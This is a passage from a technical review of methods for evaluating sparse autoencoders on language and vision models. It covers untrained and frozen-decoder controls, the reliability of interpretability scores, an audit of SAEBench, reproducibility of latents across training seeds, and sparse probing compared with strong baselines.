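where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$. The lengths work out because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so nearly any feature direction is almost perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$. Training can therefore give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever feature it likes, some thirty times what chance would provide.

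Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. But the calculation shows only that no latent can point almost exactly at the feature. A latent can still point roughly towards it, and several latents together can come closer. If ten latents with the same $\mathbf{u}$ are each active at strength 0.1, their learned parts add up to a length of 0.6. Their random parts point in different directions and largely cancel, leaving a length of about 0.25. The sum has a cosine of 0.92 with $\mathbf{u}$.

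The table fits this reading. Allowing a free part of 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69, more than half of the way to the trained SAE's value, so a dictionary with this much freedom is a poor stand-in for one that has learned nothing. Probing accuracy is no better with a free part of 0.31 or 0.60 than with none, which makes it a poor measure of how much a decoder has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues had another reason for the soft-frozen design. After 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They suggest that SAEs may improve mainly through tiny adjustments to random directions. However, directions can keep changing after reconstruction levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic.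 Reconstruction levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the directions in separately trained dictionaries kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes.

The nearest thing to a published reply is Noël's (2026) follow-up, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. Noël trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using much less data than Korznikov and colleagues. The unrestricted decoder's directions ended far from where they started, with a median cosine of 0.23 between the two. Noël then ablated single latents and measured the change in the model's predictions, relative to the size of the change to the activation. The effect for the unrestricted SAE was 2.10 times as large as for an untrained one, but only 1.11 times as large as for a soft-frozen SAE with a minimum cosine of 0.80 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.27) and 1.36 times as large as for one with a minimum of 0.90 (1.24 to 1.58). A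 tighter restriction should leave a bigger gap if the learning happens in the part of the decoder that is free to change.

The frozen SAEs thus show that common scores are poor at distinguishing dictionaries that learned their directions from those that largely did not. They do not show that trained SAEs learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train all three restricted versions and compare them all on each measure. Checking a score against an untrained SAE can expose even worse faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* reports that two benchmark scores can fall during training.

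### SAEs on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network rather than the SAE. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some networks had the weights Pythia models start with before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a further control, they ran the trained network but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that nothing linked a token to its activations.

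They trained TopK SAEs on all of these and had a language model describe and score 100 latents from each. Scores for the random input vectors were near chance, as they should be. The randomized networks scored far higher. In the largest model, their scores overlapped with those of the trained network, and reconstruction was often similar. In the smallest model, the randomized networks scored lower than the trained one, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

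A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the text. If an input is a sparse sum of feature directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse code $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so an SAE can still look for it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a small random network with such steps seemed to preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it. They leave open which of these effects explains their results.

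The latents from the two kinds of network were not alike. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of its total activity that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A latent that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract properties. In the randomized networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Such latents get high scores because they are very easy to describe.

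According to a comment under the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but attributed them partly to the interpretability pipeline used for scoring. That objection supports the paper's main point about what the scores can prove. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

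A latent from a network with random weights can have a correct label. For example, a latent labelled "the" may be active on every "the" and nothing else. Because such latents can appear without training, finding one in a trained network is not enough to show that the network learned to represent the property. To support that claim, a researcher would need latents that do not appear when the weights are random.

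### A control with outside labels

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer difference with medical images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two trained vision models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and of a BiomedParse model with random weights. They used about 910,000 CT and MRI images and tried 32 SAE configurations for each model. They then used AUC to measure how well the latents could classify the anatomy in an image. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

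| Model | Variance explained by the SAEs | AUC from the original outputs | AUC from the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.89–0.94 | 0.907 | 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.912 | 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.59–0.92 | not reported | 0.61–0.65 |

On reconstruction alone, some SAEs on the random model beat every SAE on DINOv3. In classification they were far behind.

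The classification test separates the models because its labels come from outside the SAE. A latent gets a high interpretability score if it follows *any* pattern that a judge can describe, but in this test the latents had to contain information about particular organs. The type of data probably matters too, because a random language network still receives words, which are already meaningful units, while a random vision network receives pixels, which don't individually correspond to organs.

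This control is more informative about the vision models than about the SAEs. The random model's outputs may contain little information about anatomy, in which case no dictionary could have done well. Computing an AUC directly from those outputs, without an SAE, would have settled whether they do.

Wesp and colleagues also scored latents by whether the images that activate them most show the same few organs. The random model's SAEs scored 0.04–0.20, compared with 0.36–0.71 for DINOv3 and 0.04–0.39 for BiomedParse. The random model's range overlaps with BiomedParse's, so a low-scoring BiomedParse configuration was no better than the control, although Wesp and colleagues describe the random model as well below both trained ones. They left the random model out of their test of automatically written descriptions, saying that it lacked semantic structure, but Heap and colleagues found random and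 trained networks very hard to tell apart in this kind of test.

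## Checking that the scores are repeatable

Comparing a trained dictionary with a random one makes sense only if each dictionary's score would stay roughly the same in a second test. If a new sample of passages can move either score by 0.05, a gap of 0.03 between them is weak evidence of a real difference.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when irrelevant conditions change. Which conditions are irrelevant depends on the claim. If a latent has the label "French", the label's score shouldn't depend on which French passages the judge sees, or on whether the label reads "French" or "text in French". If it does, the score is weak evidence for the label.

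### How noise hides a relationship

Psychologists model an observed score as a true score plus random error. The "true" score is only the average over endlessly many repeats, so it can still be biased. Reliability is the true scores' share of the variance:

$$\text{rel} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Random error makes scores vary more, but it doesn't make two scores vary together. Two noisy measures therefore correlate less than the attributes behind them, an effect called attenuation:

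$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Y}$$

Suppose the true correlation between latents' interpretability and their usefulness for some task is 0.7, but the interpretability score has a reliability of 0.4 and the usefulness score 0.8. The observed correlation will be 0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.40. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.57. A researcher who saw 0.40 might conclude that the two kinds of evidence have little in common, when the main problem is a noisy interpretability score.

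This affects every later comparison of two scores. A low correlation may mean that the scores measure different things, or only that one of them is noisy. The formula also assumes that the two errors are unrelated. If both scores use the same passages and the same judge, their errors may rise and fall together, which can make the observed correlation too high.

A reliable score isn't necessarily valid. Chen found that a rule of counting marked tokens could pass a fuzzing test without any description, and that rule would give much the same result every time.

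A dictionary's average score can also mislead, because it can be very repeatable even when the scores of single latents are too noisy to trust. Suppose the scores of single latents have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.2. Error then makes up 80% of the variance and has a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the errors are independent, the error in the mean of 1,000 latents has a standard deviation of 0.09/√1000, or about 0.003.

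### Changing one choice at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the four ways of scoring descriptions covered earlier. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 latents in most experiments. They then varied four choices that a researcher has to make:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or source code from GitHub.
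- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that most activate the latent.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini as the model that writes the description.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Their main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates reliability from repeated scores of the same latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within latents}}}$$

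An ICC of 1 means every latent gets the same score each time, and 0 means two scores of the same latent are no more alike than scores of two different latents. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. By a common rule, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
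|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Choosing new passages changes almost all the scores, while rewording a description has little effect except on fuzzing scores. One latent in Pythia-160M got nearly the same description in all five draws, something like "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65. Checking that descriptions agree therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

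A low ICC across corpora is less worrying, because a latent for Python code may well score badly on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

The rankings were as unstable as the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw with the ten highest from another, measuring overlap as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on either. For simulation, the overlap was 0.8 times chance on Pythia-160M and 1.0 times chance on Apertus-8B. For detection and purity, it was between 1.0 and 2.2 times chance. Fuzzing had the highest overlap, at 6.2 and 4.5 times chance, but chance overlap is so small here that even 6.2 times chance means two lists of ten share only about two latents. A researcher who picks the ten highest-scoring latents for closer study may mostly be picking latents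 that scored well by chance.

The tests were small, and larger ones should do better. Each detection score came from ten active and ten inactive passages. If the errors in different draws are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $m$ draws:

$$\text{rel}_m = \frac{m \times \text{rel}_1}{1 + (m-1) \times \text{rel}_1}$$

For detection on Pythia-160M, one draw has a reliability of 0.18. Five would give 0.52, and it would take 19 to reach 0.8.

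Averaging over latents gave stable detection scores, with a mean on Pythia-160M between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws. The mean simulation scores were unstable, at 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 in the corresponding draws on Apertus-8B. Independent errors in 239 latents would nearly cancel, and they wouldn't make the scores of two unrelated models rise and fall together. Something else that changed between draws, perhaps the order or activation strength of the passages, probably shifted the scores of all the latents at once. If so, part of the instability comes from a flaw in this procedure and not from simulation scoring in general.

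Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the effects of the four choices with the effect of SAE design, using BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs. Design accounted for 3% or less of the variance due to these five sources in seven of eight cases. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, where the paper gives 11% in one place and 15% in another. These shares depend on which corpora and designs are compared, and a corpus of source code is an extreme choice. The results are a good reason to distrust comparisons between scores from different papers. A researcher can avoid much of the problem by testing two SAEs with the same corpus, explainer and judge, and averaging over several draws.

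### Repeating the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* is an audit of SAEBench by David Chanin, one of the benchmark's co-authors. It covers six tests that score whole dictionaries, including automated interpretability and RAVEL, a test of causal editing. Two others are forms of probing in which a classifier may use only the $k$ most informative latents. The original probing test uses five datasets, and a newer one, sae-probes, uses 113.

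For SCR (spurious correlation removal), a researcher trains a probe to recognise doctors on data in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. The probe can then succeed by detecting gender. The researcher ablates the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much this improves the probe's accuracy on balanced data. For TPP (targeted probe perturbation), the researcher trains a probe for each of several professions and ablates the $N$ latents whose removal most reduces one probe's accuracy. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes.

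Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs tested once each is

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the multiplier for 95% confidence when $s$ comes from only five runs.

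| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

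At $N=50$, an SAE would need a TPP score nearly twice the mean for a single run to show that it is better. Automated interpretability looks very reliable here. This doesn't contradict the low ICCs for single latents, because the score is an average over 1,000 latents.

RAVEL's combined score is repeatable because the errors in its two parts nearly cancel. One part measures how well an edit changes the target fact, and the other how well it leaves the other facts unchanged. Each varied by almost 0.02 between runs. The errors presumably cancel because more forceful edits change all the facts more, which raises the first score and lowers the second.

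Testing each SAE several times lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3$s$ for three runs and 1.5$s$ for five, but the paper lists these values as 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$.

These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs, not to two designs, because retraining the same design changes its score. To measure this effect, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training seeds each. The version explained more than 20% of the variance in only 7 of 34 scores. Pure noise would produce such a share less than once in 1,000 trials, so these seven scores did reflect differences between the versions. Four of them were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and RAVEL's combined score. On the other 27 scores, if only one SAE of each version is tested, the version that scores best will often do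 so largely by luck.

The tests also ranked these four SAEs differently. On average, the rankings from two tests correlated at only +0.08, compared with +0.44 in another set of four SAEs that differed much more in design and sparsity. Attenuation could explain much of the disagreement, because two scores that each have a reliability of 0.1 will correlate at no more than 0.1 even if they measure the same thing. The individual correlations are also very imprecise because each is based on only four SAEs.

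### When a repeatable score is wrong

A score can be repeatable and still track the wrong thing, so Chanin looked at how scores change while an SAE trains. Taken literally, some of the scores would mean that SAEs got worse the longer they trained. TPP with 50 or more ablated latents fell during training for all four SAEs in the more varied set, and SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting of $N=10$.

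That is possible, since training might spread a concept over more latents and make it harder to remove. To find out whether the problem was in the SAEs or the scores, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data with 16,384 known features. The test included 35 SAEs of five designs, plus a perfect dictionary built from the 4,096 most common features. Chanin measured a dictionary's quality by the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones.

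- *Probing* tracked quality fairly well. At $k=16$, the rank correlation was +0.49 for single features and +0.87 for combinations of features. But on single features nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while their quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test was too easy to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.
- *TPP* had no relation to quality at its standard setting, with a correlation of −0.03. It did better (+0.42) on features for which the SAEs were not expected to have latents, which makes it hard to say what it measures.
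- *SCR* had a correlation of +0.65 at $N=10$ but −0.64 at $N=500$. Even at $N=10$, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The last result is the most damaging, because no dictionary could be better than the perfect one. This may be because a perfect dictionary has one latent for the unwanted property, so ablating ten latents also removes nine others that the probe may need. Ablating 500 would make this problem much worse, which would fit the negative correlation.

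Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE, so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, and original probing went from 0.858 to 0.857. As with the frozen decoders, these two tests give no information about directions. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. Chanin counts TPP as passing this check too, but TPP's score fell from 0.046 to 0.004, which is only about 1.5 times its standard deviation between runs.

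Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and regards sae-probes as the most reliable of the tests. The evidence against SCR and TPP is strong because they failed in several different ways, but there is weaker support for the other tests. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not check them against known features. The training experiments used a single language model, and the more varied set had only one training seed per SAE. Results on synthetic data also depend on the method used to generate it. Across variations of the data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, although each figure came from only five trained SAEs.

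### Training the dictionary again

A researcher who finds a convincing "French" latent can check whether it is repeatable by training a second SAE on the same activations from different random starting weights and looking for the same latent.

Latents have no fixed order, so a researcher comparing two SAEs first has to match their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) match every latent in one SAE one-to-one with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They do this once with encoder weights and once with decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it is matched to the same latent both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

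Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use decoder directions only and allow two latents to match the same one. They train 96 SAEs and estimate each latent's chance of reappearing:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a direction of cosine} \ge 0.7}{\text{number of other SAEs}}$$

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matching rule with three SAEs. In the table, $k$ is the number of active latents per input.

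| Study | Network and SAE | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 2 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,000 latents | 2 | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, $k=64$ | 96 | 52% reappear in at least 95% of runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, $k=64$, 128 and 256 | 3 | 64%, 56% and 3% appear in all three |

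The percentages are not directly comparable, because the networks, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of agreement between seeds: the average of the latents' best cosines, the share of latents with a best cosine above 0.7, and the share that match under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. Lim and colleagues' 3% is low partly because, at $k=256$, only 21% of the latents were active often enough to analyse. Even among those, just 16% appeared in all three SAEs.

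All three teams also gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes latents easier to match, so agreement between fully independent runs may be lower.

Longer training reduces the share of latents that almost never reappear, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. It also depends on the SAE's design. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no such latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

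SAEs that start from identical weights can agree for that reason alone, so high agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary is better. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, a popular collection of SAEs, used one random seed throughout, which may explain why another team found good matches between its layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method that raises agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. It attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, a rival design, to shared starting weights.

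### Arbitrary directions or a larger supply of features

These results could mean that dictionaries are largely arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses. The results could also mean that the network has many more features than an SAE has latents, and that each run finds a different selection of real ones.

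The second reading has some support, since many latents that appear in only one SAE have good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose found one such latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. But latents that recur in more runs have better scores on average, and even latents from a random network can have good descriptions.

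However, the sampling idea fails in its simplest form, where every feature has an equal chance of selection in each run. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. With equal chances and 42% overlap between two runs, a latent would be missing from all eight other SAEs with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1%. So some latents recur in most runs and others hardly ever do, as Gerasimov and colleagues also found.

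The latents that recur are probably not arbitrary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated interpretability scores could still be high. Recurrence therefore helps distinguish a trained network from a random one, which those scores do not reliably do. Removing the stable latents also damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

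Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable latents change from run to run but stay within much the same region of the activation space, so the latents seem to be neither pure noise nor a sample of distinct features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where eighty true features pointed in all directions and another twenty lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the eighty in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each SAE divided up the plane differently. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis again, confined to one part of the dictionary. No single run could be trusted to identify the twenty features, even though they were real. The paper doesn't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises in this way.

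How much recurrence across runs matters depends on the claim. A latent that appears in just one SAE can still be active only on French text and make a good detector. But a single run is weak evidence that the *network* represents French along that direction, and a latent's absence from a run is even weaker evidence that the network lacks the feature. A list of features that changes with the random seed can't be complete, which is a problem for researchers who have hoped to verify that a model will never lie by listing all its features. Recurrence doesn't prove that a latent is right either, since SAEs with the same training objective may all make the same mistake, such as absorption.

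Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict recurrence from a single run. Six simple statistics separated stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Contrary to what they expected, latents with close neighbours were more likely to recur. Matched latents were also active on the same tokens, so the matches weren't just due to crowded regions offering more chances of a match. The method could serve as a first filter that takes little compute, but the AUC excludes latents that recurred in only some runs, which are the hardest to classify.

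### Which repeats to run

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, offers a useful model, although it reads neurons instead of SAE latents. Wilam draws the whole set of test prompts twice and uses the disagreement between the two results as the unit for every later comparison. A difference of half a unit is then obviously too small to interpret. The same idea works for latents:

1. **Repeat the scoring.** Score each latent on at least five fresh draws of passages, with everything else fixed. Report the ICC for single latents as well as the mean and its spread. If the ICC is below 0.5, average over more draws before ranking latents or choosing any for further work.
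2. **Change the other choices one at a time.** Try a second explainer, a second judge and a similar corpus. A change of corpus that also changes the subject matter tests how widely the label applies, so report it separately.
3. **Compare SAEs under identical conditions.** Test each one several times, and report the smallest reliable difference next to the observed one.
4. **Retrain before making claims about a design.** Use at least three independent training seeds per design, and report every result, not only the best.
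5. **Look for important latents in other runs.** Give the number of SAEs in which the latent reappears, the matching rule, the cosine threshold, and whether the runs shared starting weights or data order. Check that the matched latents are active on the same text.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend publishing the scores with the corpus, the number of passages and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability. The judge's version should be published too.

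## Testing features on prediction tasks against strong baselines

Probing held up better than most of the tests in Chanin's audit, and it has a clear practical meaning. If a latent represents French, someone should be able to use it to pick out French documents. Success would be criterion evidence, and comparing the latent with other ways of picking out those documents would add incremental evidence.

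### How to run a sparse probe

A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Collect texts with labels for some property, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run the language model on each text and record the activation at one layer for the last token, which can carry information about everything before it.
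3. Encode the activations with the SAE.
4. Using only the training texts, rank the latents by how much their average values differ between the two classes, and keep the top $k$.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those $k$ latents, using the validation texts to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights.
6. Measure the AUC on the test texts and, if possible, on texts that differ from the training texts in some way, such as their language.

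If $\bar{f}_i^{(1)}$ is latent $i$'s average value on texts with the property and $\bar{f}_i^{(0)}$ its average on the others, the ranking in step 4 uses

$$s_i = \left|\bar{f}_i^{(1)} - \bar{f}_i^{(0)}\right|$$

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that ranking latents by the difference between their class means favours latents with large values. Suppose one latent averages 50 on French texts and 48 on others, with a standard deviation of 20, and another is always 1 on French texts and 0 on others. The first ranks higher because its means differ by 2 rather than 1, although the second separates the classes perfectly. Rescaling the latents fixes this, but Tyagi and Heimersheim report that it improves results only when $k$ is below about 32.

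The main baseline is an ordinary probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels and tuning effort. Small differences in the training data can matter as much as the choice of method. When Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on only 1–10 examples of spam, using 1,750 normal emails instead of a balanced number raised the AUC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045. An SAE probe trained with those extra emails could beat a linear probe trained without them solely because of the extra data.

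If a sparse probe does well, the activations contain information about the property, and a few latents make it easy to extract. If it also beats a well-tuned probe on the raw activations, the latents improve prediction. Neither result shows that the network uses the property. A network might represent an email's vocabulary in enough detail for a probe to detect spam, without itself classifying emails as spam.

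### Choosing among thousands of latents

If none of an SAE's 16,384 latents is related to the property, a researcher who tests each one at the 5% level should still expect about 819 false positives.

If the latents were independent and had continuous values, the best of 16,384 latents unrelated to the label would have an AUC of about 0.85 by chance on a sample of 20 positive and 20 negative texts. With 500 of each, it would be about 0.57. On new texts, it would be 0.5 in both cases. This inflation is therefore worst when labels are scarce, which is also where people have hoped SAEs would help most.

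Testing on fresh texts solves this if they play no part in choosing the latents. This is easy to get wrong with cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and holds out each in turn. If a researcher chooses the latents using all the data and then cross-validates only the classifier, the labels of every held-out part have already influenced the choice. The probing protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by choosing the latents again for each split, using only that split's training data. It also removes test texts that appear in the training set.

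The same caution applies to choosing an SAE. Someone who tries fifty SAEs and reports the one with the best test score has used the test set for selection.

### The 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others are hard, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The test sets average 1,945 examples. They ran most experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

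They expected SAE probes to do worse than the baselines when labels were plentiful, since an SAE discards some information. But they thought a dictionary of meaningful concepts might help when a good probe is hard to learn, so they also tested small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data.

Their main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner choosing among methods. The baseline quiver contains five methods that work on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they select the method with the best validation AUC and use its test AUC as the quiver's score. They then add SAE probes to the quiver and repeat the process.

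Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest validation AUC, so adding SAE probes to the options could lower the test AUC. Suppose the best baseline has an AUC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe gets 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. A practitioner would pick the SAE probe, and the test AUC would fall from 0.90 to 0.88. If they had picked by test AUC, adding SAE probes could never have lowered it.

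This method needs validation data that resemble the test data. The validation data don't resemble the test data when labels are wrong or the data have shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression in those two conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Picked for 14 of 113 datasets; average test AUC fell slightly |
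| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes beat the baselines on some datasets, and in some of the hard conditions the selection step chose them for as many as 40 datasets, but they did not improve average performance.

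In one failure on shifted data, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the shifted examples were in French. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. It was inactive on the French phrase, so it represented an English expression and not the idea of a living room. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents that a language model, given their descriptions, judged irrelevant. This raised the AUC on two of three shifted datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had caused much larger losses, so reliance on irrelevant latents was not the main problem.

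Probes worked better with denser SAEs and when they used more latents, while dictionary size made little difference. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a forum post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels observe that newer designs had clearly improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but that this did not seem to improve probing in difficult conditions.

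*Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's original probing test at both layers and both sparsity levels tried, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets. SAEBench's test covers far fewer datasets, so researchers who rely on it alone could easily overrate a new design.

### Early advantages that disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked for a stronger baseline. Their first results, posted a few months earlier, were more favourable to SAEs than the final ones.

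The clearest case concerns properties spread over many tokens. An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but their baseline still used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline used the highest value of each raw coordinate, which works poorly because individual coordinates of an activation usually have no meaning.

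Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a better baseline, which learns which tokens to attend to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines each token's weight, and the learned vector $\mathbf{v}$ is used to predict the property. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports 60 datasets. With either total, the changes in win rate depend on only a few datasets.

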